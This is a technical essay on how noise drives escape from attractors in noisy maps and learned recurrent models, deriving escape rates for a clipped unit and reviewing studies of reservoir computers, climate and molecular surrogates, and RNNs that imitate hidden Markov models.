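The left side is the kick that brings the state to $x_t$, and the bracket is the next kick. Demaeyer and Gaspard (2009), in *Noise-induced escape from bifurcating attractors*, rewrite this condition as a map of position and momentum. The trajectories of this map are the candidates for the most likely escape path.

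On the flat part the slope $f'$ is zero, so the condition allows no kick that ends there. Such a kick would be wasted because the next step undoes it. On the steep part the slope is $w$, and each kick has to be $1/w$ times the one before. The path therefore starts with one large kick and continues with smaller ones. Requiring it to approach 0 leaves only one possibility:

$$1,\ \frac{1}{w^2},\ \frac{1}{w^3},\ \frac{1}{w^4},\ \dots$$

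The first kick has size $1-1/w^2$, and the squares of the kicks form a geometric series, so

$$\Delta V = \frac12\left(1-\frac1{w^2}\right)^2\left(1+\frac1{w^2}+\frac1{w^4}+\dots\right) = \frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{w^2}\right).$$

For $w=1.5$ the path runs through 1, 0.444, 0.296, 0.198 and 0.132, and the barrier is 0.278. At $\sigma = 0.15$ the first four kicks are 3.7, 2.5, 1.6 and 1.1 standard deviations. Jumping from 1 to 0 in a single step has an action of 0.5, nearly twice the barrier, and would require a kick of 6.7 standard deviations, which has a probability of about $1.3\times10^{-11}$.

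### The escape rate

The barrier gives only the exponent. The rate requires the committor $q(x)$, which is here the probability that a unit at $x$ reaches $-1$ before $+1$. As long as the state stays on the steep part, the unit follows $x_{t+1} = wx_t + \sigma\xi_t$, and after $n$ steps

$$\frac{x_n}{w^n} = x_0 + \sigma\left(\frac{\xi_0}{w}+\frac{\xi_1}{w^2}+\dots+\frac{\xi_{n-1}}{w^n}\right).$$

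The noise term converges to a Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2/(w^2-1)$. The sign of the total decides which way the unit goes, so near the boundary

$$q(x) = \Phi\left(-\frac{x\sqrt{w^2-1}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example $q$ is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.23 at $x=0.1$ and 0.07 at $x=0.2$. At 0.444, where the best path lands after its first kick, it is still only about one in 2,200.

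The proof of the exit-time theorem treats escape as a series of independent attempts, as does *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) for tipping points. In most systems the attempts are only approximately independent. In the clipped unit they are exactly so, since every step that starts above $1/w$ ends at a fresh draw of $1+\sigma\xi$. Averaging $q$ over this draw adds a variance of $\sigma^2$ to the variance already in the formula. Escape then amounts to a single Gaussian variable with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2w^2/(w^2-1)$ coming out negative, and the escape probability per step is

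$$k \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{1-1/w^2}}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $w=1.5$ and $\sigma=0.15$, this is the probability of a deviation of 4.97 standard deviations, or $k\approx 3.4\times10^{-7}$. The mean escape time is about 3.0 million steps. A 15-step rollout has a chance of about $5\times10^{-6}$ of jumping, or about one in 200,000. If a shield simulated 512 rollouts before each action, roughly one check in 390 would contain a jump.

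A model that had learned a $\sigma$ 10% too large would have a mean escape time of 320,000 steps. If $w$ were 10% too large instead, the mean escape time would be about 18 million steps.

*Decay of metastable states with discrete dynamics* (Reimann, Müller and Talkner, 1994) obtains the same rate as a special case of a formula for maps made of two straight pieces, and checks the formula by iterating the probability density numerically. For a slope of 1.5 at the boundary and a flat piece at the attractor, the formula's rate was 19%, 3.0% and 0.4% above the numerical rate in three cases with successively smaller rates. The formula treats every attempt as lasting one step, but a few last longer. It also counts some paths that climb back above $1/w$, where the real unit would lose its progress. At $\sigma=0.15$ these two effects together make $k$ about 2% too high.

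### First crossings and short rollouts

The escape rate rises over the first several steps of a rollout before levelling off. In an example from Reimann and colleagues with $w=2$ and $\sigma=0.224$, trajectories start near the attractor and count as escaped once they pass $-0.5$. The rate reaches 35% of its final value at the third step, 78% at the fifth and 97% at the eighth. For the unit with $w=1.5$ and $\sigma=0.15$, started exactly at 1, the probability of being across the boundary at step 15 is about $3.9\times10^{-6}$. Multiplying $k$ by 15 overestimates this probability by almost a third.

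The mean first-passage time out of the basin is shorter than the mean escape time because it counts even brief crossings. In the double well, first crossings are twice as frequent as lasting escapes. The unit, however, jumps over the boundary and is then more likely than not to continue to the other attractor. The ratio of the mean escape time to the mean first-passage time is therefore between one and two, so the mean first-passage time is between 1.5 and 3.0 million steps. Müller, Talkner and Reimann (1997), in *Rates and mean first passage times*, showed that this ratio still differs from two in the limit of weak noise when a process can jump across the boundary.

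A one-dimensional map also allows a direct calculation. Talkner, Hänggi and colleagues (1987), in *Discrete dynamics and metastability*, work with an equation for the mean first-passage time $t(x)$ from a state $x$ in a basin $I$:

$$t(x) = 1 + \int_I P(y\,|\,x)\,t(y)\,dy .$$

Here $P(y\,|\,x)$ is the probability density of moving from $x$ to $y$ in one step. The first term counts the next step, and the integral averages the remaining time over all landing points still inside the basin. Discretizing $x$ on a grid gives a system of linear equations. In continuous time, a particle that starts on the boundary leaves at once. In discrete time, a state on the boundary may jump back inside, so its mean escape time is positive. For symmetric noise, Talkner and colleagues prove that this time is always less than half the maximum.

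They also derive an upper bound on the mean escape time, one divided by the probability of leaving in a single jump. In the example this gives about $8\times10^{10}$ steps, more than 25,000 times the true value. The bound is correct, but a safety argument needs a lower bound, since an upper bound guarantees only that escapes are at least this frequent.

### Why the bare exponential and Kramers' formula are wrong

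Two shortcuts can be used to estimate the escape time. The first uses $e^{\Delta V/\sigma^2}$, where $\Delta V$ is the barrier. The second replaces the unit with a differential equation that has the same average motion and noise variance per unit of time, and applies Kramers' formula. For $w=1.5$ they compare as follows, with all times in steps.

| | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.15$ | $\sigma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
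| Bare exponential | 1,040 | 230,000 | $1.2\times10^{12}$ |
| Mean escape time, $1/k$ | 10,300 | 3.0 million | $2.2\times10^{13}$ |
| Kramers' formula | 37,000 | 24 million | $2.7\times10^{15}$ |

The bare exponential is 13 times too short at $\sigma=0.15$. It compares the height of a bell curve 4.97 standard deviations from its centre with the height at its peak. The escape probability is the area under the curve beyond that point. The curve falls so steeply there that the area is small even compared with the height:

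$$k \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{4\pi\,\Delta V}}\ e^{-\Delta V/\sigma^2}.$$

The prefactor is about 0.08 in the example, and the next correction lowers it by another 4%. Because the prefactor is proportional to $\sigma$, the gap between the bare exponential and the corrected estimate widens slowly as the noise weakens. The bare exponential is still adequate for a rough estimate of the exponent.

A more serious problem with Kramers' formula is that its barrier is too high. The matching differential equation has drift $f(x)-x$. Its potential rises by $\frac12(1-1/w)$ from the attractor to the boundary, so its barrier is $1-1/w = 0.333$, which is 20% higher than the unit's. At $\sigma=0.15$ this alone makes the predicted escape time almost 12 times too long. Kramers' prefactor of 8.9 is smaller than the unit's 12.9, which reduces the total error to a factor of eight. Since the main error is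 in the exponent, it grows quickly as the noise weakens, and at $\sigma=0.1$ the predicted time is 120 times too long.

The barriers differ because the drift in the differential equation opposes the noise throughout the escape, while the unit takes a whole kick before responding at the next step. The unit's first kick, from 1 to 0.444, has an action of 0.154, compared with 0.235 for the same move in the differential equation. From there to the boundary, the unit needs slightly more action, 0.123 compared with 0.099, but its total is still lower.

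This error depends on how far the state moves in one step. Suppose the unit is made sluggish, so that it covers only a fraction $\beta$ of the distance to its next noiseless value:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \beta\,\big[\mathrm{clip}(wx_t,-1,1)-x_t\big] + \sigma\xi_t .$$

The general formula of Reimann and colleagues also gives the barrier of this unit, which is 83% of the corresponding continuous barrier for $\beta=1$, 96% for $\beta=0.5$ and 99.9% for $\beta=0.1$. Demaeyer and Gaspard find that the continuous approximation also works when an attractor is close to merging with its basin boundary, because the motion between them is then slow and each step is small. For the clipped unit, the ratio of the barriers is $\frac12(1+1/w)$, which approaches one as $w$ falls to one and the two attractors approach the point where they lose stability.

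One should therefore check the step size before using a differential equation fitted to a recurrent model to estimate its escape rate. The one-step predictions would not reveal an error in the rate, because the differential equation has the right drift and noise at every state.

### Smooth units

Most networks use smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent instead of a clip function, and their escape rates rarely have a closed form. Demaeyer and Gaspard (2013), in *Trace formula for activated escape in noisy maps*, derive a general rate of the form $A\,e^{-\Delta V/\sigma^2}$ for one-dimensional smooth maps. They use the linear operator that advances the probability density by one step. If trajectories can escape permanently, the largest eigenvalue of this operator is slightly below one, and the escape rate is minus the logarithm of that eigenvalue. In the weak-noise limit, the eigenvalue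 depends on the least-action path, the slope at the boundary and the second derivatives of the action along the path.

They compared the formula with simulations of the logistic map and an exponential map. The estimated relative errors were about 4% for the barrier and about 25% for the prefactor. This is good agreement for such a calculation, but a 4% error in the barrier would change the escape time in the example by a factor of 1.6.

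The prefactor in this formula does not depend on the noise, while the clipped unit's prefactor is proportional to $\sigma$. They differ because of how a shift in time affects an escape path's action. In a differential equation, starting the path slightly earlier or later leaves its action unchanged, and all the shifted copies contribute to the rate. In a map, a path shifted by a fraction of a step goes through different points and generally has a higher action. Demaeyer and Gaspard assume that this increase is negligible, which is reasonable for a map that takes small steps but not for the clipped unit. Reimann and Talkner (1995), in *Escape rates for noisy maps*, drop this assumption for symmetric maps with two attractors and find a prefactor that depends on the noise in a complicated way.

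They also explain why maps are harder than differential equations even in one dimension. A one-dimensional double-well differential equation satisfies detailed balance, meaning that in the long run each transition is as frequent as its reverse, but a noisy nonlinear map usually does not. The map's quasipotential has no general formula and can have kinks close to the boundary, where one family of paths replaces another. The asymmetry is clear in the clipped unit, where the escape path begins with a large jump, while the noiseless path from near 0 back to 1 begins with tiny steps that grow.

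### When one rate is not enough

A single escape rate implies exponentially distributed waiting times. In *Metastability of Random Maps*, Marcondes and Vaienti (2026) give conditions under which randomly perturbed maps of an interval have such waiting times. They study a resolvent equation, a linear equation built from the rates at which the process moves between states. If its solution becomes nearly constant within each well as the noise weakens, then jumps between wells behave like a Markov chain. Their result holds from any starting point in a well, while most earlier results of this kind averaged over starting points.

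The theorem doesn't cover the clipped unit. It requires the map to be one-to-one on each of finitely many pieces, but the flat part of the clip function sends a range of states to the same value. The worked examples are expanding maps, where the motion inside each well is chaotic and never settles at a fixed point. The clipped unit doesn't need such a theorem, because each return above $1/w$ erases its memory.

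Reimann and colleagues describe a case where the exponential law fails. They put a chaotic region between the attractor and the exit, so an escaping trajectory must enter this region and then leave it. If the time spent in the region is comparable to the time spent at the attractor, the probability of escaping at a given step starts near zero, rises and then falls, which no single rate can reproduce. A three-state Markov chain (attractor, chaotic region and outside) agreed very well with their simulations. Someone who estimated a constant rate from the early part of such rollouts would underestimate the later risk.

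Unlike a single unit, a network with several units can leave an attractor in many directions. *Noisy time series generation by feed-forward networks* considers a network that receives its own past outputs as input and has several periodic attractors. It derives the mean escape time from one of these attractors for weak noise and a weakly nonlinear map, and supports the result with simulations. *Mean First Passage Time in Periodic Attractors* derives a similar result by reducing the problem to one dimension. It assumes that the most likely escape route follows the valley between the attractor and the nearest saddle, so only the component of the noise along this route matters.

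That reduction is a conjecture, as the paper acknowledges. It is plausible when a strong restoring force keeps the state in the valley, but in the Maier–Stein model a drift with circulation can give a detour a lower action than the direct route. Testing the conjecture for a trained network would require minimising the discrete action over all the state variables.

### The law of the noise

The calculations so far assume Gaussian kicks. Many sources of noise are only approximately Gaussian, usually because they are sums of many small random contributions. The approximation is most accurate for ordinary fluctuations and least accurate in the tails, on which escape depends.

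Bressloff and Newby (2013), in *Metastability in a Stochastic Neural Network*, analyse this problem in a model of a population of neurons. The number of active neurons jumps up and down at random, at rates that depend on the synaptic current. Between jumps, the current changes smoothly in response to the number of active neurons. For some parameter values, the population has two stable levels of activity. If the neurons switch much faster than the synapses respond, the current averages over many jumps, and one can use a diffusion approximation, which replaces the jumps with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

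The approximation is accurate for fluctuations around either level of activity but breaks down for the rare transitions between them. The population switches levels only when an unusual number of neurons stays active for a long time. The probability of this depends on the full distribution of the jumps, and two distributions with the same mean and variance can give very different probabilities. Because the transition time depends exponentially on the barrier, even a small relative error in the barrier can change it by a large factor.

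Bressloff and Newby instead calculate the barrier from the jump process. They write the long-lived distribution around one level of activity as the exponential of an unknown function divided by a small parameter, and derive an equation for that function from the jump rates. They then match this solution to a separate one near the basin boundary to get the prefactor, which they find can contribute significantly to the transition rate. *Quasistationarity and extinction for population processes* (2024) uses a related method for populations that die out, and derives a formula for the extinction time that is analogous to Kramers' but based on the jump process.

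Suppose the clipped unit still has $w=1.5$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.15, but the noise is Laplace, so its density decays exponentially in the distance from zero rather than in the square of that distance. Large kicks are then much less rare. The negative log-density of a kick grows in proportion to its size, so splitting the escape into several kicks no longer makes it more likely, and the most likely way out is a single jump. Repeating the calculation of $k$ with these tails gives an escape about once in 10,000 steps, roughly 300 times as often as with Gaussian noise.

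If the noise is instead uniform with the same standard deviation, the largest possible kick is 0.26, so a unit at 1 can fall no lower than 0.74. That is still on the flat part, so the next step starts again from exactly 1 and the unit never escapes. More generally, escape is impossible if no kick can exceed $1-1/w$, which is 0.333 here. Talkner and colleagues make the same point for a class of periodic maps, showing that bounded noise cannot drive the state out of an attractor that persists under a constant push of the maximum size in either direction.

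| Noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ | Mean escape time in steps |
|---|---|
| Laplace | about 10,000 |
| Gaussian | about 3.0 million |
| Uniform | infinite |

Checking the mean and variance of one-step predictions would not distinguish these three units. Discarding Gaussian draws beyond two standard deviations removes fewer than 5% of them, but it limits each kick to 0.30 and makes escape impossible. The categorical variables in DreamerV3 are also bounded, since each can take only a fixed number of values, but whether this prevents a jump depends on how far those values can move the recurrent state.

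## A reservoir computer trained on a bistable signal: does a learned model jump at the right rate?

The clipped unit's slope and noise level determine its escape rate, and the example fixes both in advance. A world model has to learn such quantities from data and may get them slightly wrong. Researchers have tested whether a learned model still jumps at the right rate by training a reservoir computer, a simple kind of recurrent network, on a signal whose true jump rate is easy to measure.

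A reservoir computer typically contains several hundred units with random connections that never change. An input signal drives the units, and training adjusts only the weights that turn their activity into an output. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning noise-induced transitions by multi-scaling reservoir computing*, trained such networks on signals that jump between stable states. A preprint by Lin and colleagues had appeared under the same title in 2023. Their equations are

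$$r_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,r_t + \alpha\tanh(A r_t + W_{\rm in}u_t), \qquad \tilde u_{t+1} = W_{\rm out}\,r_{t+1}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the signal at step $t$, $r_t$ is the activity of the units and $\tilde u_{t+1}$ is the predicted next value. The matrices $A$ and $W_{\rm in}$ keep their random starting values. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights, gives $W_{\rm out}$ in a single calculation.

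### Separating the motion from the noise

The leak $\alpha$ sets the time scale of the network. In the main example $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each unit keeps 80% of its activity from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues also made the connections between units extremely weak (the largest eigenvalue of $A$ has a modulus of 0.0012). Almost all the memory therefore comes from the leak, and each unit is close to a running average of a nonlinear function of the last few inputs. Averaging suppresses the independent kicks and keeps the slower motion. With a larger $\alpha$ the network responds more to each kick, and with a smaller one it lags further behind the signal.

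Lin and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by trial and error. They run the trained network without noise from ten starting points and check that each run settles at the correct stable state. If the stable states are unknown, they compare the power spectrum of the predictions (how the variance is spread over frequencies) with that of the data. They then adjust the other settings the same way. The ten runs test whether the noiseless model has the right attractors, but they don't measure the barrier between them.

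The noise comes from the prediction errors on the training data, $\eta_{t+1} = u_{t+1} - \tilde u_{t+1}$. During a rollout, the network receives its own last prediction plus a random draw from the distribution of these errors:

$$\hat u_{s+1} = \tilde u_{s+1} + \eta_{s+1}.$$

This is a noisy map like the clipped unit, but its state also includes the network's memory. The noise enters at the output, whereas in some other recurrent networks noise inside the network drives the switching.

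A prediction error contains both the real noise and the network's own error. Lin and colleagues note that the network may approach the stable states faster or slower than the real system does, which makes the extracted noise too weak or too strong. In their main example, they multiplied the noise by 1.1, which improved the predictions. The correction is reasonable, but if one chooses the factor by looking at the jumps, a later match between predicted and real jumps is partly a result of fitting.

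### How well the jumps matched

The main example is a particle in a double well with drift $5(u-u^3)$ and a noise variance of 3 per unit of time, which Lin and colleagues recorded at intervals of 0.01. They trained a network of 800 units on 10,000 steps, then compared 100 predicted series with 100 simulated ones. The histograms of the number of jumps in 10,000 steps and of the time between jumps agreed closely.

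Jumps are common in this system because the ratio $\Delta V/\varepsilon$ is only 0.83, compared with 5 and 10 in the earlier double-well example. The exact formula for the mean time from one valley to the other gives about 230 steps, so a training series contains roughly 40 jumps. The particle is also 43% as likely to be at the top of the hill as at the bottom of a valley, so the network gets plenty of data about the boundary. The jump rate is also fairly insensitive to errors in the learned noise. If the noise were 10% too weak, the mean wait would rise only to about 300 steps.

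Lin and colleagues also tried a two-dimensional system whose drift has a rotational component as well as a downhill one. The predicted and simulated jumps again agreed over 100 runs. The researchers counted a jump only if the signal stayed across the boundary for 50 steps, which excludes most brief crossings. When one well is much steeper than the other, their method may need separate settings for each well, because the signal relaxes at different speeds in the two.

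The test on experimental data used length measurements of talin, a protein that switches between a folded and an unfolded state. A network trained on 25,000 measurements reproduced the waiting times in a 100,000-step prediction. Training on 7,500 measurements still worked, but 6,000 gave visibly larger errors. The minimum number of measurements probably depends on how many jumps they contain, so a protein that switched ten times less often would need a much longer record.

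All of these examples treat the noise as white, meaning each kick is independent of earlier ones. Coloured noise is correlated over time and can be partly predictable. Lin and colleagues drove a double well with one variable of the Lorenz-63 model, a chaotic system of three equations. They trained a second reservoir on the noise extracted from the 580 steps before a jump, then used it to continue the noise for 300 steps. The average of 50 such predictions closely followed the real signal through the jump. However, they chose a window they knew contained a jump, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would predict a jump that never happens. This kind of forecast is also impossible when a rollout draws fresh, independent noise at each step, because then only the jump rate can be learned.

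### Why other methods failed to jump

Lin and colleagues tried several other methods on the double well. SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, describes the motion with a few terms from a library of candidate formulas. A version that also estimates the noise did not reliably find the stable states or reproduce the jumps. An older version failed even after filters had smoothed the data, and an ordinary recurrent neural network also failed. FORCE learning, another way to train the output weights of a recurrent network, reproduced the jumps in the double well but needed more computation, and it did not fully reproduce those of the protein.

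Their explanation is that these methods are mainly designed to remove noise and recover the deterministic motion. This is plausible, because a network that minimises squared error learns the average next state, and a rollout made of averages settles at an attractor and stays there. The comparison is therefore better evidence for adding the noise back than for using reservoirs in particular.

Later results with SINDy support this reading. Böger, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Response Theory Probe for Learned Stochastic AI Simulators, Tested on Lorenz-63*, fitted SINDy to a noisy version of the Lorenz-63 model and added noise to its rollouts. The fitted model then failed their statistical tests about as rarely as the true system did. SINDy had a considerable advantage, since its library included the exact terms of the equations and the researchers supplied the true noise strength.

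### The right histogram with the wrong dynamics

The Lorenz-63 state circles one of two wings and switches between them at irregular times, even without noise. The study therefore tests whether a learned model switches at the right frequency, not whether it crosses a high barrier at the right rate. The study's method is still useful for rare jumps. Böger and colleagues also applied every test to 50 fresh runs of the true system to find out how often a perfect model would fail by chance. The true system failed in 2% to 6% of runs, depending on the test.

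They trained one small network on the same data in several ways. They trained one version to predict the average velocity over 0.01 units of time, then ran it with steps of 0.001. It collapsed onto a single wing in 33 of 80 rollouts. It had learned its target well, but the shorter steps require the instantaneous velocity, which differs from the average over an interval. A version trained to predict the next state never collapsed like this, but its median switching frequency was about 27% too low. When training covered several consecutive steps, the network switched about 5% too often.

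A reservoir computer reproduced the distribution of visited states in 76 of 78 rollouts. In 26 rollouts, it passed every test of long-run statistics and had the right average response to a constant push. Yet 20 of those 26 misrepresented the slow modes, the patterns of deviation that take longest to die away. Only 3 of 48 true runs that passed the same tests failed in this way.

Slow modes matter because, in a system with two deep basins, the slowest mode is the exchange of probability between the basins. Its decay rate is the sum of the two escape rates, but the long-run distribution depends only on their ratio. A model that jumps ten times too often in both directions therefore still spends the correct share of time in each basin, and its histogram of states may look perfect.

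### Surrogates for oceans, mixtures and molecules

A surrogate is a learned model that replaces a slow simulation. Hillier, Sleeman and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Surrogates for Emulating Stochastic Climate Tipping Dynamics*, built one for the collapse of ocean circulation. The original simulator divides the ocean into six regions and randomly changes the flow of fresh water every quarter of a year. For each test condition that led to a collapse, they ran both models with 1,000 noise sequences. The surrogate's mean collapse times in the Atlantic correlated with the simulator's at 0.987, and the standard deviations correlated at 0.964.

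These figures are impressive, but a correlation across conditions would be just as high if the surrogate's collapses came late by the same factor in every condition. The surrogate also had an easier task than a world model, because it received the actual noise sequence as an input during training. It had to learn how the ocean responds to each disturbance, but not how large the disturbances are. Hillier and colleagues chose only training runs that contained at least one collapse. The results are therefore better evidence about the timing of collapses than about their probability.

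They report running 67,000 simulations, each covering a thousand years, in 4 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 31 hours on one ordinary processor core, a 465-fold speed-up. Only about 1.5% of randomly chosen simulations contain a collapse, so the speed helps in collecting enough examples.

The same study shows that two models can be similarly accurate on a single prediction but differ widely over a full rollout. When the models had no access to future noise, a competing model, iTransformer, had an error only 10% higher than the surrogate's on a single prediction. Over a full rollout, its error was three times the surrogate's, and its predicted collapse times had a correlation of 0.23 with the true ones, compared with 0.85 for the surrogate.

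Sun, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning noisy phase transition dynamics from stochastic partial differential equations*, studied a case closer to barrier crossing. A metastable mixture of two substances stays mixed until a random fluctuation produces a large enough droplet (nucleation). Their surrogate model predicts the flow of material between neighbouring cells and learns a separate noise strength for each flow. They trained it on mixtures that separate spontaneously, without a barrier, and tested it on a mixture just inside the metastable range. The mean time until a droplet appeared was 6.2 over 40 runs, compared with 7.0 in the original simulation. A version of the model without noise never produced a droplet.

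The surrogate clearly learned something that transfers to nucleation, but a mixture so close to the edge of the metastable range has a low barrier. The predicted times were also less spread out than the real ones, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the lack of barrier crossings in the training data. Even if the mean is right, too narrow a spread is a problem for short rollouts because it implies too few early jumps.

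Learned models have done worse in molecular simulation, where the barriers are much higher. In *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, Weare and Dinner (2026) review learned emulators that advance a molecule by long time steps, and conclude that they often lose statistical accuracy over the times needed to observe rare events. They expect improvement to require better data from the transition region and better treatment of memory, which arises when an emulator follows only some of the molecule's variables.

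### How small errors become large ones

The clipped unit shows why high barriers are harder. Suppose its true slope $w$ is 1.5 and its true noise level $\sigma$ is 0.15, and a model learns one or both slightly wrong. The formula for the unit's escape rate then gives these times.

| Learned values | Mean escape time in steps | Jumps rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| $w=1.5$, $\sigma=0.15$ (correct) | 3.0 million | 1 |
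| $w=1.6$, $\sigma=0.15$ | 10 million | 3.5 |
| $w=1.5$, $\sigma=0.135$ | 59 million | 20 |
| $w=1.6$, $\sigma=0.135$ | 270 million | 90 |

Noise that is 10% too weak makes the unit's jumps 20 times rarer, but in the double well of Lin and colleagues it would lengthen the wait by only about 30%. The escape time depends exponentially on the ratio of barrier to noise variance, which is 12.3 for the unit and 0.83 for the double well. A small relative error in $\sigma$ therefore changes the logarithm of the escape time by roughly twice this ratio times the error. A model has to learn $\sigma$ to within about 3% to get the unit's jump rate right to within a factor of two.

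Errors in the slope and the noise can also cancel. A model with a slope of 1.6 and noise 4.7% too strong would have exactly the right escape rate. Adjusting the noise until the jumps match, as one can with the factor of 1.1, may therefore hide an error in the deterministic part of the model.

Neither mistake changes the usual training error much. The mean squared error of a point prediction does not depend on the model's noise level. The wrong slope affects only the 1.3% of steps that start below the flat part, and on those steps the two predictions differ by at most 0.063, so learning a slope of 1.6 raises the mean squared error by less than 0.3%. Someone comparing two models on this score could easily choose the wrong one.

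The states that determine the transition rate have the least data. On its most likely escape path, the unit drops below 0.4 at the second kick. In an ordinary run, fewer than one step in 10,000 lands below 0.4, so a training record of 10,000 steps may well contain none. A flexible network would then have to extrapolate the map in that region. The record also gives little information about large kicks. The largest of 10,000 Gaussian draws is typically about 3.9 standard deviations, and a model that only resamples recorded kicks can never produce one larger than the largest in the record.

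In *Learning Task-Specific Predictive Models for Scientific Computing*, Yin and Li (2025) examine this mismatch in general. They prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, the error of a calculation that uses a learned model is at most a constant times the model's largest error on the points the calculation visits. The average error over the training data gives no such guarantee when the model cannot represent the true function exactly. In one example, they search for the easiest path between two valleys of an energy function. Samples from the long-run distribution cluster in the valleys, so a network trained on them has large errors near the pass. They observe that a larger sample from the same distribution would not change this, because the valleys would still dominate the average error.

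Their remedy is to give more weight to training points near the current estimate of the path, retrain, recompute the path and repeat. This produced a more accurate path, but it requires some data near the pass. Weare and Dinner similarly recommend choosing starting points that cover the transition region, because the probability of states on the barrier under the long-run distribution shrinks exponentially with the barrier's height. For a world model, that would mean collecting real trajectories that begin near the basin boundary, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous with a real robot.

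### Checks that would reveal a wrong rate

The noise level is the easiest part to check. If one can start the real system many times from the same state, the spread of its next states measures the noise unaffected by errors in the learned motion. With 10,000 repetitions, the estimate of $\sigma$ has a standard error of about 0.7%, so a 10% error would be obvious. The check should cover several states, including some near the boundary, and compare the tails as well as the variance.

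One can check the motion near the boundary by starting the real system and the model from the same state and comparing their committors, the probabilities of reaching the other attractor first. For the clipped unit at $x=0.1$, the true committor is 0.228. A model with noise 10% too weak gives about 0.204, and one with a slope of 1.6 gives about 0.203. As Weare and Dinner note, the standard error of a committor $q$ estimated from $M$ runs is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/M}$. With 3,000 runs of the real system it would be 0.008, small enough to detect either mistake. Each run takes about six steps, so the test needs fewer than 20,000 steps, while waiting for one spontaneous escape takes 3 million on average.

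Comparing waiting times directly is the most convincing test when jumps are common enough. The mean of $n$ independent waits has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so an accuracy of 10% requires 100 jumps, which would take 300 million steps for the clipped unit. It is also worth scoring held-out runs of the real system in the same way as the model, as Böger and colleagues do, so that ordinary sampling variation does not count as an error.

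If jumps are too rare, it may be possible to strengthen the noise in both the real system and the model. At $\sigma=0.2$ the clipped unit escapes about every 10,300 steps, while a unit with a slope of 1.6 takes about 21,000. Twenty escapes, which take roughly 200,000 steps, would be enough to reveal the difference. This test assumes that jumps follow a similar route at both noise levels. It can detect that a model has learned the wrong noise level only if it multiplies the model's own noise and the real system's noise by the same factor, instead of setting both to the same value.

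## Recurrent networks trained to imitate hidden Markov models: how noise drives switching inside a network

A trained network can switch between distinct kinds of behavior without having an attractor for each, whereas every method so far has treated a jump as an escape from an attractor of the noiseless map. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione et al., 2025) shows this in networks trained to switch at random. Without noise, each of these networks has only one attractor, so someone who looked only for attractors might conclude that it never switches.

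### Training a network to switch at random

A hidden Markov model moves between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities, and at each step it emits a symbol whose distribution depends on the current state. Researchers use such models to divide animal behavior into phases. The simplest model in the study has two states, switches between them with a probability of 5% per step, and emits the symbol typical of its current state 99% of the time. The others have up to five states in a row, three states that all connect to each other, or four states in a ring.

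Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce similar sequences. The activity $h_t$ of the units follows

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + W_{\rm in}x_t),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $x_t$ is a fresh vector of independent Gaussian draws. The network turns its activity into three scores, one for each symbol, and a further random draw picks a symbol with probabilities that depend on the scores. Most of the analysis concerns networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs.

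Training minimised the Sinkhorn divergence between a collection of generated sequences and a collection of target sequences, because both the network and its target are random and comparing single sequences would be uninformative. The divergence is calculated by pairing generated sequences with target sequences so that the total distance within pairs is small, and it falls as the two collections become more alike. The trained networks closely matched the target in how often each symbol appeared, how often the symbol changed and how likely each symbol was to follow another.

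### One fixed point instead of several

When Torre and colleagues turned off the noise, the network's activity always settled at a single fixed point, although one might expect an attractor for each hidden state. With noise, the activity circulated in one direction along a closed orbit and slowed in regions that were each associated with a different symbol. The networks that imitated the three-state and ring models had several such orbits, each connecting a pair of slow regions.

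This result may be partly due to the architecture. The published equation has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), so without noise, multiplying a state by a positive number multiplies the next state by the same number. If any nonzero state were a fixed point, all its positive multiples would be fixed points too, and the network would not return to the original state after a small disturbance along that line. Zero is therefore the only fixed point that can attract all nearby states. A network with biases could have several attractors, so the study does not show that its result holds for recurrent networks in general.

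The same argument applies to noise. Without biases, doubling every noise input to a network that starts at zero doubles its activity at every step but never changes which score is largest. The orbit therefore grows in proportion to $\sigma$, and the switching times don't change. In the double well, by contrast, weaker noise made escapes exponentially rarer. Torre and colleagues report that the size of the orbit grows linearly with the variance $\sigma^2$. This is incompatible with the published equation, so the trained networks may have biases that the equation omits, or the growth may be only roughly linear. Counting the switches at several noise levels would help settle the question.

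### Clusters, kick-zones and kick neurons

To find where switching begins, Torre and colleagues started short rollouts from many states and measured each state's mean first-passage time, the average number of steps before the largest score changed. This time was more than 8 steps in the slow regions, which they call clusters, where nearly all small disturbances shrink. It was 2 to 8 steps in the kick-zone just downstream of each cluster, where disturbances grow in a few directions. It was less than 2 steps in the transition regions beyond the kick-zones.

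They also ran 30 rollouts from the same state, using either the same noise or new noise for each. When the noise differed, rollouts that began in a cluster spread out, with some leaving the cluster and others returning to it. Rollouts that began in a transition region stayed close together even when the noise differed. Noise therefore determines when the network leaves a cluster but has little influence on the route it takes afterwards.

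In the network that imitates the two-state model, six units that Torre and colleagues call kick neurons start the switches, three for each direction. Inside a cluster, the three that start switches out of it are silent because their total input is far below zero. In the kick-zone, their input is close to zero, so a small fluctuation can activate them. These three excite each other and inhibit the other three. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate noise. Each population excites itself and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other group of kick neurons.

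Torre and colleagues tested this explanation by changing parts of the network while keeping the starting state and the noise sequence the same. Silencing the kick neurons kept the activity in its cluster, as did removing the noise input to the corresponding larger population. Removing the noise input to units outside these populations did not stop the switching. Doubling either the activity of the kick neurons or the noise input to the population made the network's activity overshoot the opposite cluster.

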